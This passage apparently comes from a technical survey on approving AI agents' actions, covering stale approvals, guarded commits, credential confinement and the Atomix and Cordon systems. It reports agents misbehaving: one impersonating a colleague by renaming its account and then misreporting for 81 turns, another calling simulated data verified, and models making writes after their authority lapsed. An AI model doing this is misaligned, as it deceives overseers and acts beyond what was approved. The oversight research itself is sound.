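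The second column is the chance that a prepared transaction's locks make someone wait. For a branch, which makes nobody wait, it is the chance of a conflict at the merge. If all 40 pairs share a branch and any conflict stops the merge, the merge fails 93% of the time after an eight-hour review. If each pair has its own branch, about 37 merge and two or three need another review. A saved plan with a condition on every line behaves like the separate branches.

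For a saga, the number of steps matters as well as the time. If each step can be compensated with probability $p$, independently of the others, a refusal can undo all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. If $p = 0.98$, a 50-step task can be fully undone 36% of the time, and a 200-step task less than 2% of the time. For our 40 cancellations, the figure is 45%. If failures cluster, as when the payment service is down, a complete undo is more likely, but more steps remain in place when it fails. Waiting also lowers $p$, because deadlines for undoing steps pass. Once the van has left the warehouse, its parcels can't be redirected.

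*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a compromise for medium-risk actions, which is to notify the user and allow a brief window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Over half of the waits in TraceLab were longer than 30 seconds. Such a window helps someone who is already watching, but for anyone else the action becomes final before they see the notice.

### Approvals that were right when given

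A lock protects only the data it covers, but an approval may depend on other data, such as how much of a shared budget is left. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Agents A and B each want to transfer one credit, from different accounts.

| Order of events | Spent at the end |
|---|---|
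| A checks the budget and pays. B then checks it | 10, and the system refuses B |
| A and B both check the budget, then both pay | 11 |
| A checks and asks a person. B pays. The person approves, and A pays without a new check | 11 |
| The same, but the system checks again after the approval | 10, and the system refuses A |

In the second and third rows, the team overspends although each check was correct when the system made it. The database detects no conflict because the two transfers change different accounts. This resembles write skew, except that the time a person spends reading leaves much longer for the second change to happen.

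Peng and Wu's standard for a correct system is that all completed actions could be put in some order in which each decision was right at its own place. If $S_i$ is the state just before request $r_i$, and $P$ is the policy, then

$$d_i = P(r_i, S_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, r_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny,} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the effect of the action. The order also has to respect real time, so a later request can't ignore an action that had already finished. A request waiting for a person has no place in the order until it is resolved, and its place then is at the end of the wait. Peng and Wu tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. Programs that checked first and paid afterwards let about 80 through, while their prototype, MasuGate, let through exactly 50.

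MasuGate can protect a pending approval in several ways. In one test, a transfer waited about a second for a simulated approval while 16 other transfers used different budgets and one competed for the first transfer's budget.

| During the wait | The 16 others | The competitor | The approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock on everything | Wait | Waits | Goes through |
| No lock, but a new check after approval | Proceed | Takes the money | Refused |
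| A hold on that budget | Proceed | Waits, then refused | Goes through |
| A reservation of the amount | Proceed | Refused at once | Goes through |

Checking again, known as revalidation, keeps the team within its limit but can waste the reviewer's work. In a larger test, where other transfers competed for the same budgets, every pending approval lost its basis under revalidation. Holds and reservations preserved all the approvals but were somewhat slower. With a real reviewer, a hold could keep a competing transfer waiting for half an hour. A reservation gives that transfer an immediate answer, but may reject it to protect a request that the reviewer then refuses.

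Reservations suit quantities such as money, stock or seats. The system can't reserve a fact, such as that a customer hasn't upgraded the "spare" account, so it has to check that again. Payments through outside services are also difficult, and Peng and Wu leave them to future work. The suggested approach is to reserve the budget first, send the request with an idempotency key, and release or use up the reservation once the outcome is known.

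Approvals go stale at very different rates. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in simulators of five systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a sensor network, an online marketplace and a job dispatcher. The study used a fixed rule to decide whether each proposed action was acceptable, first under current conditions and then under the conditions eight simulator steps later. Depending on the simulator, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were right at first had become wrong. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator, and no people took part, so these rates don't carry over to human reviewers.

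A faster answer would help in only some of these systems. In the marketplace, the share of all verdicts that had changed, in either direction, rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, the share was already near 48% after one step and barely changed after that.

Shraga and colleagues then added a gate that estimates how long each approval will last. It divides the margin $m$, the distance between the current value and the limit, by $v$, the average recent change per step:

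$$\delta = \frac{m}{v},$$

up to a fixed maximum. If the approval is older than $\delta$, the system uses a fallback instead. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the only system in which they compared performance, the gate left the average score unchanged at −960, while a fixed deadline for every approval lowered it to −1,200. The fixed deadline also threw out approvals that were still good.

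Suppose approving a refund would leave $600 in the day's refund budget, and other refunds use about $100 an hour. The approval is therefore estimated to stay valid for six hours. One unexpected refund of $700 would invalidate it immediately, which is why Shraga and colleagues call their rule a heuristic. The system should use the estimate to decide when to ask for approval again, and still check the budget just before paying the refund.

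They propose that every approval carry a "freshness contract": the action and the data that the approver checked, the time of that data, a rule for expiry or revalidation, and a fallback. An approval's age counts from when the system read the data. If the system reads the data for the reviewer's screen at 10:40 and the reviewer clicks at 14:05, the approval is already three hours and 25 minutes old. A screen that rereads the 40 pairs every five minutes and marks any that have changed would reduce that age. At the rate assumed above, the chance of an unmarked change when the reviewer clicks would be under 3%, however long the request had been open.

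*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) allows an old approval to be reused for a new request only after a fresh check of the policy, the context and the age of the reviewer's credentials.

### Many small decisions or a few large ones

Suppose an agent makes 45 calls and a person takes 4 minutes to answer each approval request. Approving every call separately means 180 minutes of waiting. Grouping the work into three phases, such as investigating, preparing the merges and releasing the outside effects, reduces the wait to 12 minutes plus the extra time needed to read three longer lists. Phases are quicker as long as each list takes less than 56 extra minutes to read.

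These assumptions are close to what Liu and colleagues found for Copilot, where the average session had 43.6 tool calls. But the number varied widely. The median session had 13 calls, which would mean 52 minutes of waiting, and one session in ten had more than 111, or over seven hours of waiting. Not every call needs an answer, though, since more than a third of them only fetched a file.

People may also read larger requests more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of plans. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, because most single actions are harmless and a user may reject a plan just to improve it. In a separate test, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. A reviewer who had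 to approve each of our 45 calls separately would see almost that many prompts.

Reviewers can miss harm that builds up over several small requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, sending the auditor a file looked harmless until reviewers learned what the agent had put in it. In a large request, a reviewer can miss a single bad merge, such as the father and son, who are one line among 40. Unless the reviewer can strike out single lines, rejecting that merge means rejecting the whole phase and discarding 39 good ones.

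One review has to come just before the first irreversible effect. If the reviewer has time for others, Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, offer an argument about where to put them. They assume that the agent's work drifts further from what the person wants with every stage since the last review, and that each review takes longer as the work grows. For a fixed number of reviews at stages $s_1, \ldots, s_K$, the aim is to minimise

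$$\text{total drift} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c(s_k),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of a review at stage $s$. They prove that in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never shrink, so reviews come close together at first and may spread out later. If reading cost nothing, the gaps would be equal, give or take one stage.

Luo and Ding tested this with language models as reviewers. Web pages built in ten sections averaged 7.74 out of 10 for quality when reviews came after sections 1, 3 and 6. The average was 7.56 with evenly spaced reviews, 6.58 with late ones (after sections 7, 8 and 9), and 4.36 with no review. With only ten pages, the first two scores are too close to rank. In a second task, summarizing earlier research, all the schedules with reviews scored about 5, so the timing of reviews made little difference.

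The case for increasingly long gaps between reviews also assumes that the reviewer rereads everything each time. If the reviewer reads only the changes since the last approval, the total amount of reading is the same however the earlier reviews are spaced, so even spacing is about as good. There is still a reason not to leave every review until the end.

### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs by groups of agents and trace each failure back to its first error. In the main set of 88 runs, the median first error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the error showed in the result was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88, the first error came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption.

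In a 50-step task, an error 18% of the way through occurs at step 9. A reviewer who finds it only at the end has to undo 42 steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being undone successfully, the chance of undoing all 42 is 43%. A reviewer who finds the error after step 15 has only seven steps to undo, and the chance of undoing them all is 87%.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents had read or received evidence of the mistake before the failure, but they acted on it in only seven. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

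Wang and colleagues also had the model judge which controls would have reached each error:

- an independent judge that reads the unused evidence, 74% of runs
- a task description and limits fixed at the start, 67%
- checking beliefs against the actual environment before acting, 43%
- human review, 33%

Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after the restore. Refusing a merge and rolling back may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer also corrects the agent's instructions, for example by telling it that accounts with different dates of birth belong to different people.

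These percentages are judgements about recorded runs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which the model placed the first error later than the human labellers' decisive step, but they report no systematic human check of the model's annotations. The sample also provides little evidence about real effects, because the agents changed nothing outside their own workspace in 92 runs.

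In a run from another collection, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some program code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything for other people. A person asked to approve those two would have had a good chance of stopping the run near its start, without reading the other 96.

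### Working ahead of the reviewer

An agent can submit the first phase of a task for approval and continue with the second on a branch while someone reviews the first. If the reviewer refuses, the only loss is the discarded work. Anthropic describes a customer, the self-driving company Nuro, whose agents run overnight and have finished code changes ready for review in the morning. Working ahead also avoids part of the extra computation needed to restart an idle agent. Liu and colleagues found that after more than ten minutes of silence, the stored computation that lets a model resume efficiently was almost always gone.

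Whether working ahead is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer refuses. If reviewers refused phases as often as Claude Code users reject plans (39% of the time), work two unapproved phases ahead would survive only 37% of the time, since $0.61^2 \approx 0.37$. At the 3% refusal rate for single actions, it would survive 94% of the time. Working ahead therefore wastes the least work where approval is nearly automatic and the most where the reviewer makes a real difference.

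The agent also has to stop at the first call whose real result it needs, which in our job is the first cancellation. If the second phase builds on the first, the reviewer's screen has to compare the second phase with the live data, as with any branch that starts from another branch.

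## Tying an approval to the action that runs

A reviewer may approve a merge at 14:05 that a program carries out at 18:00. By then the reviewer has closed the screen, and the program has only the recorded decision, which in many systems is a log line such as "Alice approved".

That log line can't authorise anything, because a program relying on it would have to guess which accounts Alice meant, whether she saw the spare row's store credit, and which version of the company's rules applied. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a commit needs a condition that a program can check, and logs only describe past events. Signing the line doesn't help much. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) points out that a genuine signed approval may cover an earlier version of the work or the policy.

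Tying an approval to the action mattered less before agents, because the person who approved a code change usually merged it themselves. Now the agent may hold the login used to merge while the person reads the change somewhere else.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval faults, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, the code editor Cursor showed users a command without its arguments when asking for approval. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change that should have ended it, as when the agent OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the approval. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they provide little evidence of how common such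 faults are elsewhere.

### Four conditions for a commit

In the guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, each approval is a structured record in a ledger that programs can add to but not alter. Before performing an outside action, such as cancelling a subscription, a small program called the adapter checks the ledger. It acts only if four conditions hold.

1. *Every path to the action crosses a fitting approval.* The agent's plan is a graph of steps, and a validator checks that no route reaches the action without the right kind of approval. Before acting, the adapter also checks the route that the run actually took. The model never supplies this route, because it could leave out a step. If the payment service refuses a cancellation and the agent turns to writing off the invoice, the approval for the cancellation doesn't count.

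2. *The policy and the records stay fixed.* When the transaction starts, the system notes which version of the company's policy applies and how far the ledger extends. The decision must rest on that same version and those same records.

3. *The action matches what the reviewer approved.* The record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content. If anyone changes one character of the email after approval, the hashes differ and the adapter refuses to send it. A reviewer who edits the email creates three hashes, for the old text, the edit and the new text, and only the new text can go out.

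4. *A reused approval passes fresh checks.* The policy must be the same, the new case must match the old one, and the earlier reviewer must still have the authority to approve it. The system then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. A reused approval can't serve as the source for another reuse.

The second condition keeps a decision consistent with the rules it was made under, but those rules may since have changed. If a transaction stays open overnight, the adapter applies yesterday's policy to it. The third condition has a similar gap, because the text of a cancellation stays the same even if the customer has since upgraded the "spare" account. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses both problems in a system for changing servers and networks. Just before a change, the broker requires the policy version to be current and compares the live state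 with the state recorded at approval. A company can also cancel all outstanding approvals at once by raising a shared counter. The broker rereads the counter every five seconds and makes no changes if it can't reach the counter.

An approval record also needs proof that the reviewer, not the agent, made it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed standard for agent logins, uses the reviewer's passkey, a secret key that stays on a phone or computer. The passkey signs a hash that covers the specific action, so an agent can't use the signature for a different one. People can't read a hash, so the reviewer depends on the screen to show what it stands for. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the screen to display only stored evidence that has its own hashes, and the record to name the version of the display program.

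### Who holds the key

The agent can bypass all these checks if it can call the payment service itself. Credential confinement prevents this by giving only the adapter the password or key for the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues list three ways to arrange it: a short-lived key that works for a single approved action, a network block that lets only the adapter reach the service, or a sandbox in which the agent can only ask the adapter to act. With confinement in place, an attacker who takes over the agent can prevent commits but can't forge an approval. An attacker who takes over the adapter or the ledger can defeat the whole design.

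Their design assumes the agent is confined and leaves each company to provide that confinement. This is a large assumption for coding agents. Claude Code and Cursor restrict an agent's access to files and the network, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that both typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials.

He and Yu reach the same conclusion about certificates, their term for signed approvals. Unless only the broker holds the credentials, a certificate becomes a "post-hoc audit artifact". They explain how to enforce this on two common platforms. On Amazon's cloud, an organisation-wide rule can reject risky changes from anyone except the broker. On Kubernetes, the agent's account can read and propose but has no permission to create, change or delete protected objects.

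After its checks, the broker creates a temporary key for the change. On Kubernetes the key lasts 60 seconds, but Amazon's minimum is 15 minutes. Platform permissions can also be too broad. A key may allow the broker to open any port on a particular firewall, so the request has to pass through a proxy that compares it with the approved details. Our payment service might have the same problem if its keys allow every kind of cancellation and can't be limited to account 8813.

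Hiding a key from an agent does not ensure that the agent's actions have been approved. Anthropic describes a setup in which the system builds a code repository's access token into the connection when it creates Claude's sandbox. Claude never handles the token, which protects the token from theft, but commands that upload code still work from inside the sandbox. Without a further check on the server, Claude could upload a change that nobody has approved. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a credential vault in which the agent's code completed a call to an outside service without ever holding a reusable key. The paper lists authorising the action and human approval among the remaining risks.

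### What replayed records can test

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of their design on 271,035 public records of people reviewing code changes by agents, machine translations for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. They identified when an earlier decision could have replaced a new review, and compared the reused decision with the person's decision in that review.

| Records | Number | Reviews that reuse avoided | Share of all records where reuse differed from the person |
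|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Much of the difference comes from what counts as "the same case". Two code changes matched only if the repository, the change and the results of automatic checks were all the same, which is rare. Translations matched if they had the same source text and language pair, and writing suggestions matched if they had the same preceding text and prompt. Neither of the last two definitions includes the draft that the person was judging, which may partly explain why reused decisions sometimes differed from the person's. They differed in about 38% of the writing reviews that reuse avoided.

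The same danger exists in our job. If the system treated all pairs of records with the same name and address as the same case, correctly approving the merge of one duplicate could also authorise merging a father's record with his son's.

Other rules that were tested skipped review altogether. One let a translation through if it was short, came from a low-risk source and passed checks on its terms and structure. It avoided another 8.21% of all reviews but added disagreements equal to 5.20% of all records, so it differed from people in about 63% of the cases it skipped. The records contain only approvals and edits, so in most of these disagreements a person had probably improved the text. A keyword search through 25,004 disagreements found clumsy wording, misplaced phrases and wrong terms, but could classify only 13.8% of them. The ledger showed which rule had caused the extra disagreements.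 A rule for code changes that touched only documentation did much better, raising the share of avoided reviews from 0.9% to 8.5% while overall disagreement stayed near 0.1%.

The person may have been wrong or preferred another phrase, so disagreement isn't the same as error. It also doesn't measure harm, since a poor writing suggestion is easy to delete, while a poor translation goes on a public website.

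The validator for the first condition was tested separately on 999 invented plans. Some lacked an approval, some had the wrong kind, and others had approvals on only some of their branches. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. This shows that the algorithm handles the three faults its designers built into the plans, but not whether an agent could get around the adapter.

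Replay can't show that either. The researchers didn't run the design in a live system or compare it with existing approval tools. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers assigned valid credentials to 75% of the records at random and faulty ones to the rest. The reuse figures in the table don't account for credentials, and real credential checks would lower those figures.

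### Parts that are true only separately

An approval depends on several facts, and a system that checks each one separately can accept an action that nobody has authorised. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with one support ticket, now at version 8, and two approvals for the same change.

| | Given for version | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, its owner revoked it |

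Suppose a program checks that some approval is in force and finds approval 3. It then checks that some approval covers the current version of the ticket and finds approval 4. Both results are correct and up to date, so the program makes the change. But approval 3, the only one in force, was for an earlier version of the ticket.

The error lies in the order of two words, "some" and "every". Let $J$ be an approval with its supporting facts, and $s$ one of the conditions it must meet. The faulty program checks the first formula below, and a sound one checks the second:

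$$\forall s\, \exists J: J \text{ meets } s \qquad\qquad \exists J\, \forall s: J \text{ meets } s.$$

Santos-Grueiro's remedy requires every supporting fact to identify the approval it belongs to, and a single approval to meet all the conditions. If a second approval is complete and current, the action can go ahead even though the first has lapsed. A computer-checked proof shows that this rule never accepts the mixed case above, provided that the services issuing approvals are honest and never reuse an identifier. So far, the mixed case has appeared only in constructed tests, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

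The check also has to happen in the same step as the write, because someone can revoke an approval between the two. LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then runs the approved call without checking again. Santos-Grueiro tested five models with it on tasks in which the ticket or its approval changed during the pause. LangChain carried out all 28 writes without valid authority. With a check added before the tool and another inside the database transaction, the system refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

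When the model does have a turn, telling it the rule isn't enough. In another test, the instructions allowed the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, but the approval or one of its conditions changed partway through the task. Without a notice of this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authority, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. In 22 of the 36 tasks, the model's tools couldn't have revealed what had changed. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead 8 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead 9 times. With a notice, their totals across all 36 tasks fell to one and zero, respectively. A notice is therefore well worth sending, but an approval can still lapse after the model last sees its status.

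Binding an approval too tightly can block valid changes. All five models sometimes put two changes to one ticket in a single request. If the reviewer approved both at version 7, the first change moved the ticket to version 8 and made the approval of the second stale. A reviewer who approves a merge and an address correction for the same customer would be surprised to find only the merge done. In other runs, the system refused a change because someone had edited an unrelated field. An approval to merge 8812 and 8813 should depend on the names, dates of birth and subscriptions that the reviewer relied on, so a new phone number shouldn't cancel it.

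A database can check an approval and write the change in one step if it holds both the approval and the data. When two services hold them, in Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. If the reviewer withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the change can still happen until the permit expires. Our outside payment service would have to agree to accept such permits. Otherwise, the adapter can only check the approval just before it sends the cancellation, which leaves a small gap between the two steps.

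### Approving early and admitting later

Sometimes the exact action is known long before it should happen. A company may finish a report at noon for release at 18:00, so a reviewer can read it in the afternoon without delaying the release. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a design for this situation. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact request. At release time, an adapter rebuilds the request from the data that is about to go out, and a local gate checks it against the pass. Before the request can leave, the gate marks the pass as used, updates any spending limit and writes a receipt, all in a single database transaction.

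When eight programs presented the same pass at once, the gate admitted only one. An earlier version read the clock before waiting for the database lock, so a pass could expire during the wait and still get through. The gate now reads the clock after it has the lock.

Comparing hashes is only a small part of this check. Wang built 1,360 test cases that the gate should refuse, and the full check refused them all. A check that only compared the action with the approved one let 1,200 through, because an expired or already used pass still matches its action. Checking only the operation type and target, which is closer to ordinary tool permissions, let 1,300 through. Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so another set would give different proportions.

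Wang, who works for Ond Holdings, also timed 4,800 writes to Microsoft's cloud storage. Approving in advance shortened the last step but not the whole job. With one worker, 95% of the last steps took at most 11 milliseconds instead of 25, while the average time from preparation to confirmed storage rose from 53 milliseconds to 4.3 seconds. Most of the increase came from preparing a whole batch before sending any of it. The approver was a program, so the study doesn't show whether the design would save a person time. Approving in advance would help only where the work has to wait anyway and its content is final.

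The gate also checks each pass against a local copy of the policy, so if a manager withdraws a permission elsewhere and nobody updates the copy, the pass still works. Two gates with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same pass. If the machine crashes after the gate admits a request but before the request is sent, the pass is used up although nothing has happened. A reviewer's screen should therefore show "approved", "admitted", "sent" and "confirmed" as separate stages.

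### A perfect match with a wrong decision

Suppose the reviewer mistakes the father and son for one customer and approves the merge. All four conditions still hold: the approval is the right kind, the policy hasn't changed, the hashes match and only the adapter holds the key. The system therefore merges the two accounts as approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish that a decision by a reviewer, a policy or an automatic rule was correct.

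The ledger can help afterwards because it records what was on the reviewer's screen. If the two dates of birth were missing, the company can add them to what every reviewer must see before a merge. If they were there and the reviewer overlooked them, the ledger can't show whether a different layout would have changed the decision, and the company would need experiments with people to find out.

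## Experiments with systems that hold effects until commit

Atomix, Cordon and the data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction*, three research systems from 2026, keep an agent's changes pending until they pass a check. The tests used scripts and programs in place of human reviewers, so the results show how well the software holds effects back and how long this takes, but not how well people decide which changes to approve.

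### From a tool call to a final effect in Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, which sits between an agent and its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the data a call reads or changes, classifies the call's effect and supplies an idempotency key. A transaction covers one phase of work, such as merging one pair of accounts, and goes through four steps.

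1. *Execute.* The agent calls its tools. Reversible effects, which include database writes and refundable reservations, happen immediately. Local file changes and irreversible effects such as emails wait, and the agent gets an acknowledgement instead of a result.
2. *Seal.* Once every call has returned, the software that runs the agent closes the transaction. If a late call tries to add an effect, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.
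3. *Check for earlier work.* Each transaction $T$ has a number $e(T)$. For every account or file $r$, Atomix keeps a marker $F_r$, which advances to a number $e$ only after every transaction on $r$ with a number below $e$ has committed or aborted. $T$ can commit only if $F_r \ge e(T)$ for every $r$ that it reads or changes. If two agents work on account 8812, the later transaction has to wait for the earlier one. It then aborts and starts again if the earlier one changed something it had read.
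4. *Settle.* If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the waiting emails, applies the waiting file changes and accepts the effects that have already happened. If it aborts, Atomix discards everything that was waiting and compensates for the rest in reverse order.

Just before settling, Atomix can run a program that may veto the transaction. A company would use this program to check whether a change makes sense, because Atomix doesn't check that itself. In a test with 22 invalid changes, Atomix committed all 22 without such a program and none with it.

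The program could also wait for a reviewer's answer. The seal would help, because no call could add an effect after the reviewer had seen the list. But Atomix runs database writes immediately, so the son could read his father's orders while the reviewer was still deciding. To prevent this, a developer would have to delay the merge until the reviewer answered, even though Atomix can reverse it. Atomix also checks for outdated reads before it runs the veto program, and it tracks only changes made through its own adapters. The system therefore has to reread account 8812 after the reviewer answers, in case a clerk edited it during the review.

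While the reviewer decides, no later Atomix transaction on the same accounts can commit. Work on other accounts can continue because each account has its own marker. In a test with 64 agents working on separate data, a single lock on all the data made them wait an average of 2.4 seconds per task, while separate markers caused no waiting. A single lock held during a person's review could stop all the agents for hours.

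### Faults and unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether tasks still finish properly when tool calls fail. Some simulated faults stopped a call before it took effect. Others hid the reply after the call had taken effect, delivered the call twice, or broke a compensating action. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or leftover effects. The main test used 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop from the τ-bench collection, and smaller tests used websites and desktop programs. With faults in 30% of calls, the clean success rates were as follows:

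| Method | Online shop | Websites | Desktop programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 57% | 37% |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the agent's saved state and run again | 53% | 53% | 37% |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 3% | 48% | 32% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Saga | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| No transactions | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Without faults, Atomix completed 60% of a sample of ten shop tasks, so the faults seem to have lowered its completion rate only a little. But it beat checkpoint replay in the shop by only one task, 17 to 16, and the two were still statistically tied in a larger test with 114 runs and fewer faults. Its large lead over the other methods also depended on the setting, since locks with a log and rollback came much closer to Atomix outside the shop.

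The pattern of faults also mattered. When about 12% of calls failed in bursts of three, as they might during an outage, Atomix completed 67% of the shop tasks and an agent without transactions completed 60%. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the fault rates to stress the systems, not to match real services. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Newer models would probably finish more tasks, but the choice of model has less effect on whether an email is held until commit, because the adapter's code controls that.

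The email test more closely resembles a reviewer's refusal. Each task included an email that should go out only if the transaction committed, and the researchers made transactions abort for five reasons. The table shows the number of unwanted emails sent per 100 trials.

| Reason for the abort | Atomix | Saga | Checkpoint replay | Atomix with the wrong effect class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
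| The agent chose another branch | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent had read outdated data | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A check vetoed the commit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A call timed out | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All 500 trials | 0% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Every system also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its perfect score by blocking everything.

In each of the five situations, a method leaked either every email or none, so the overall percentages depend on which situations the researchers chose. Sagas leaked 80% of the emails because they failed in four of the five. The veto is the situation most like a reviewer's refusal, and even sagas and the mislabelled version of Atomix held the email back there, while the agent without transactions sent it. Atomix does better than sagas in the other four situations, where a task goes wrong before anyone has refused it.

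Try-confirm-cancel and the method with locks and a log also leaked none of the 500 emails, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. The results depend heavily on how thoroughly someone connects the tools. In another test, the researchers set up try-confirm-cancel only for the database, and it sent the email from every discarded branch. The researchers also wrote small versions of all the rival methods inside one test program, so the results compare mechanisms rather than finished products.

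A last test combined competing agents, faults and confirmation emails. With faults at the 30% setting, 65% of Atomix's runs had no conflict, outdated write, unwanted email or duplicate. Three alternatives scored 62% or 63%, another statistical tie. Unlike Atomix, one of them made agents wait, another rejected many commits, and the third, try-confirm-cancel, needed more code per tool.

### Checking a whole task in Cordon

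*Cordon*, published in June 2026, treats a whole task as one transaction because some harm is visible only across several steps. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal for this job, but the message may reveal the key.

While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read but other programs can't. It holds messages and other outgoing effects in an outbox. It also records which earlier results went into each later step, so it can trace a message back through a summary to the logs, for example. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks these connections, the pending changes and the agent's permissions together. It then commits the files and releases the messages, discards both, or holds an action for a person's approval. Each approval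 covers one action and one destination for a limited time.

If the system crashes while running a command, Cordon requires manual review because it cannot determine how far the command got. A reviewer may therefore have to resolve a partly completed run as well as approve planned changes.

Cordon's designers tested it on 45 risky tasks, each pairing one of nine kinds of existing defence with one of five kinds of risk, such as sending out a secret or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent let the harmful effect through in every task. Adapters modelled on the existing defences stopped the effect in 14 tasks, missed it in 26 and in five detected it only after it had happened, while Cordon stopped it in all 45.

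In one case, a helper command wrote to a settings file for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. The command would have looked ordinary to a reviewer who saw only the tool call. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, found the change and blocked it before it reached the real file.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would do elsewhere. The same team chose the risks, wrote Cordon's rules and built the imitation defences. A system that tracks connections between steps should also do well on tasks designed to hide harm in those connections. Each defence faced only its own five tasks, so the test doesn't show how many of the tasks a company would stop by using several defences together.

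On ordinary tasks, Cordon scored 90.0% on τ-bench, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both scored 100% on a set of command-line tasks. These scores measure task completion, not how often Cordon interrupted a person for a harmless action.

A refusal also has to leave the files as they were. Cordon's designers scripted five failed tasks, ran each three times, and compared Cordon's rollback with three ways of undoing changes in Git. They then checked whether the work could continue.

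| Method | Median rollback time | Median time for the whole recovery test | Median file differences left | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left untracked files behind. Adding the clean command removed those files, but the recovery still failed on a task in which the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon rolled back fastest, although its whole test took longest because it does much of the work before anything fails. A reviewer would care far more about 73 leftover changes after clicking "refuse" than about either difference in speed. A private branch of the file system would have been a harder comparison than these Git commands, which aren't designed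 to restore everything a program may change.

### How much time holding effects takes

When a script approved everything, Cordon raised the mean task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When the script rejected everything risky, the mean fell to 23.6 seconds because the rejected tasks ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time than with the unprotected agent, so each scripted approval must have taken about 12 or 13 seconds. If approval instead took 86 seconds, the median wait in the TraceLab sessions, the same task would take about 105 seconds.

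The savings, not counting approval time, came partly from fewer model calls, which fell from 162 to between 119 and 127 over the 45 tasks. The paper attributes the drop to Cordon stopping long, unsafe runs early. Every task in this set was risky, so there is no reason to expect a similar saving on harmless work.

Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the time not spent on approvals. Atomix's bookkeeping added only a few microseconds per step, but that figure excludes the kind of work Cordon does when it copies a folder and checks a whole task. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a delay of about 1.8 seconds per operation, or 14.5%, for a system that takes file snapshots. All these delays are short compared with the time a person needs to read a request.

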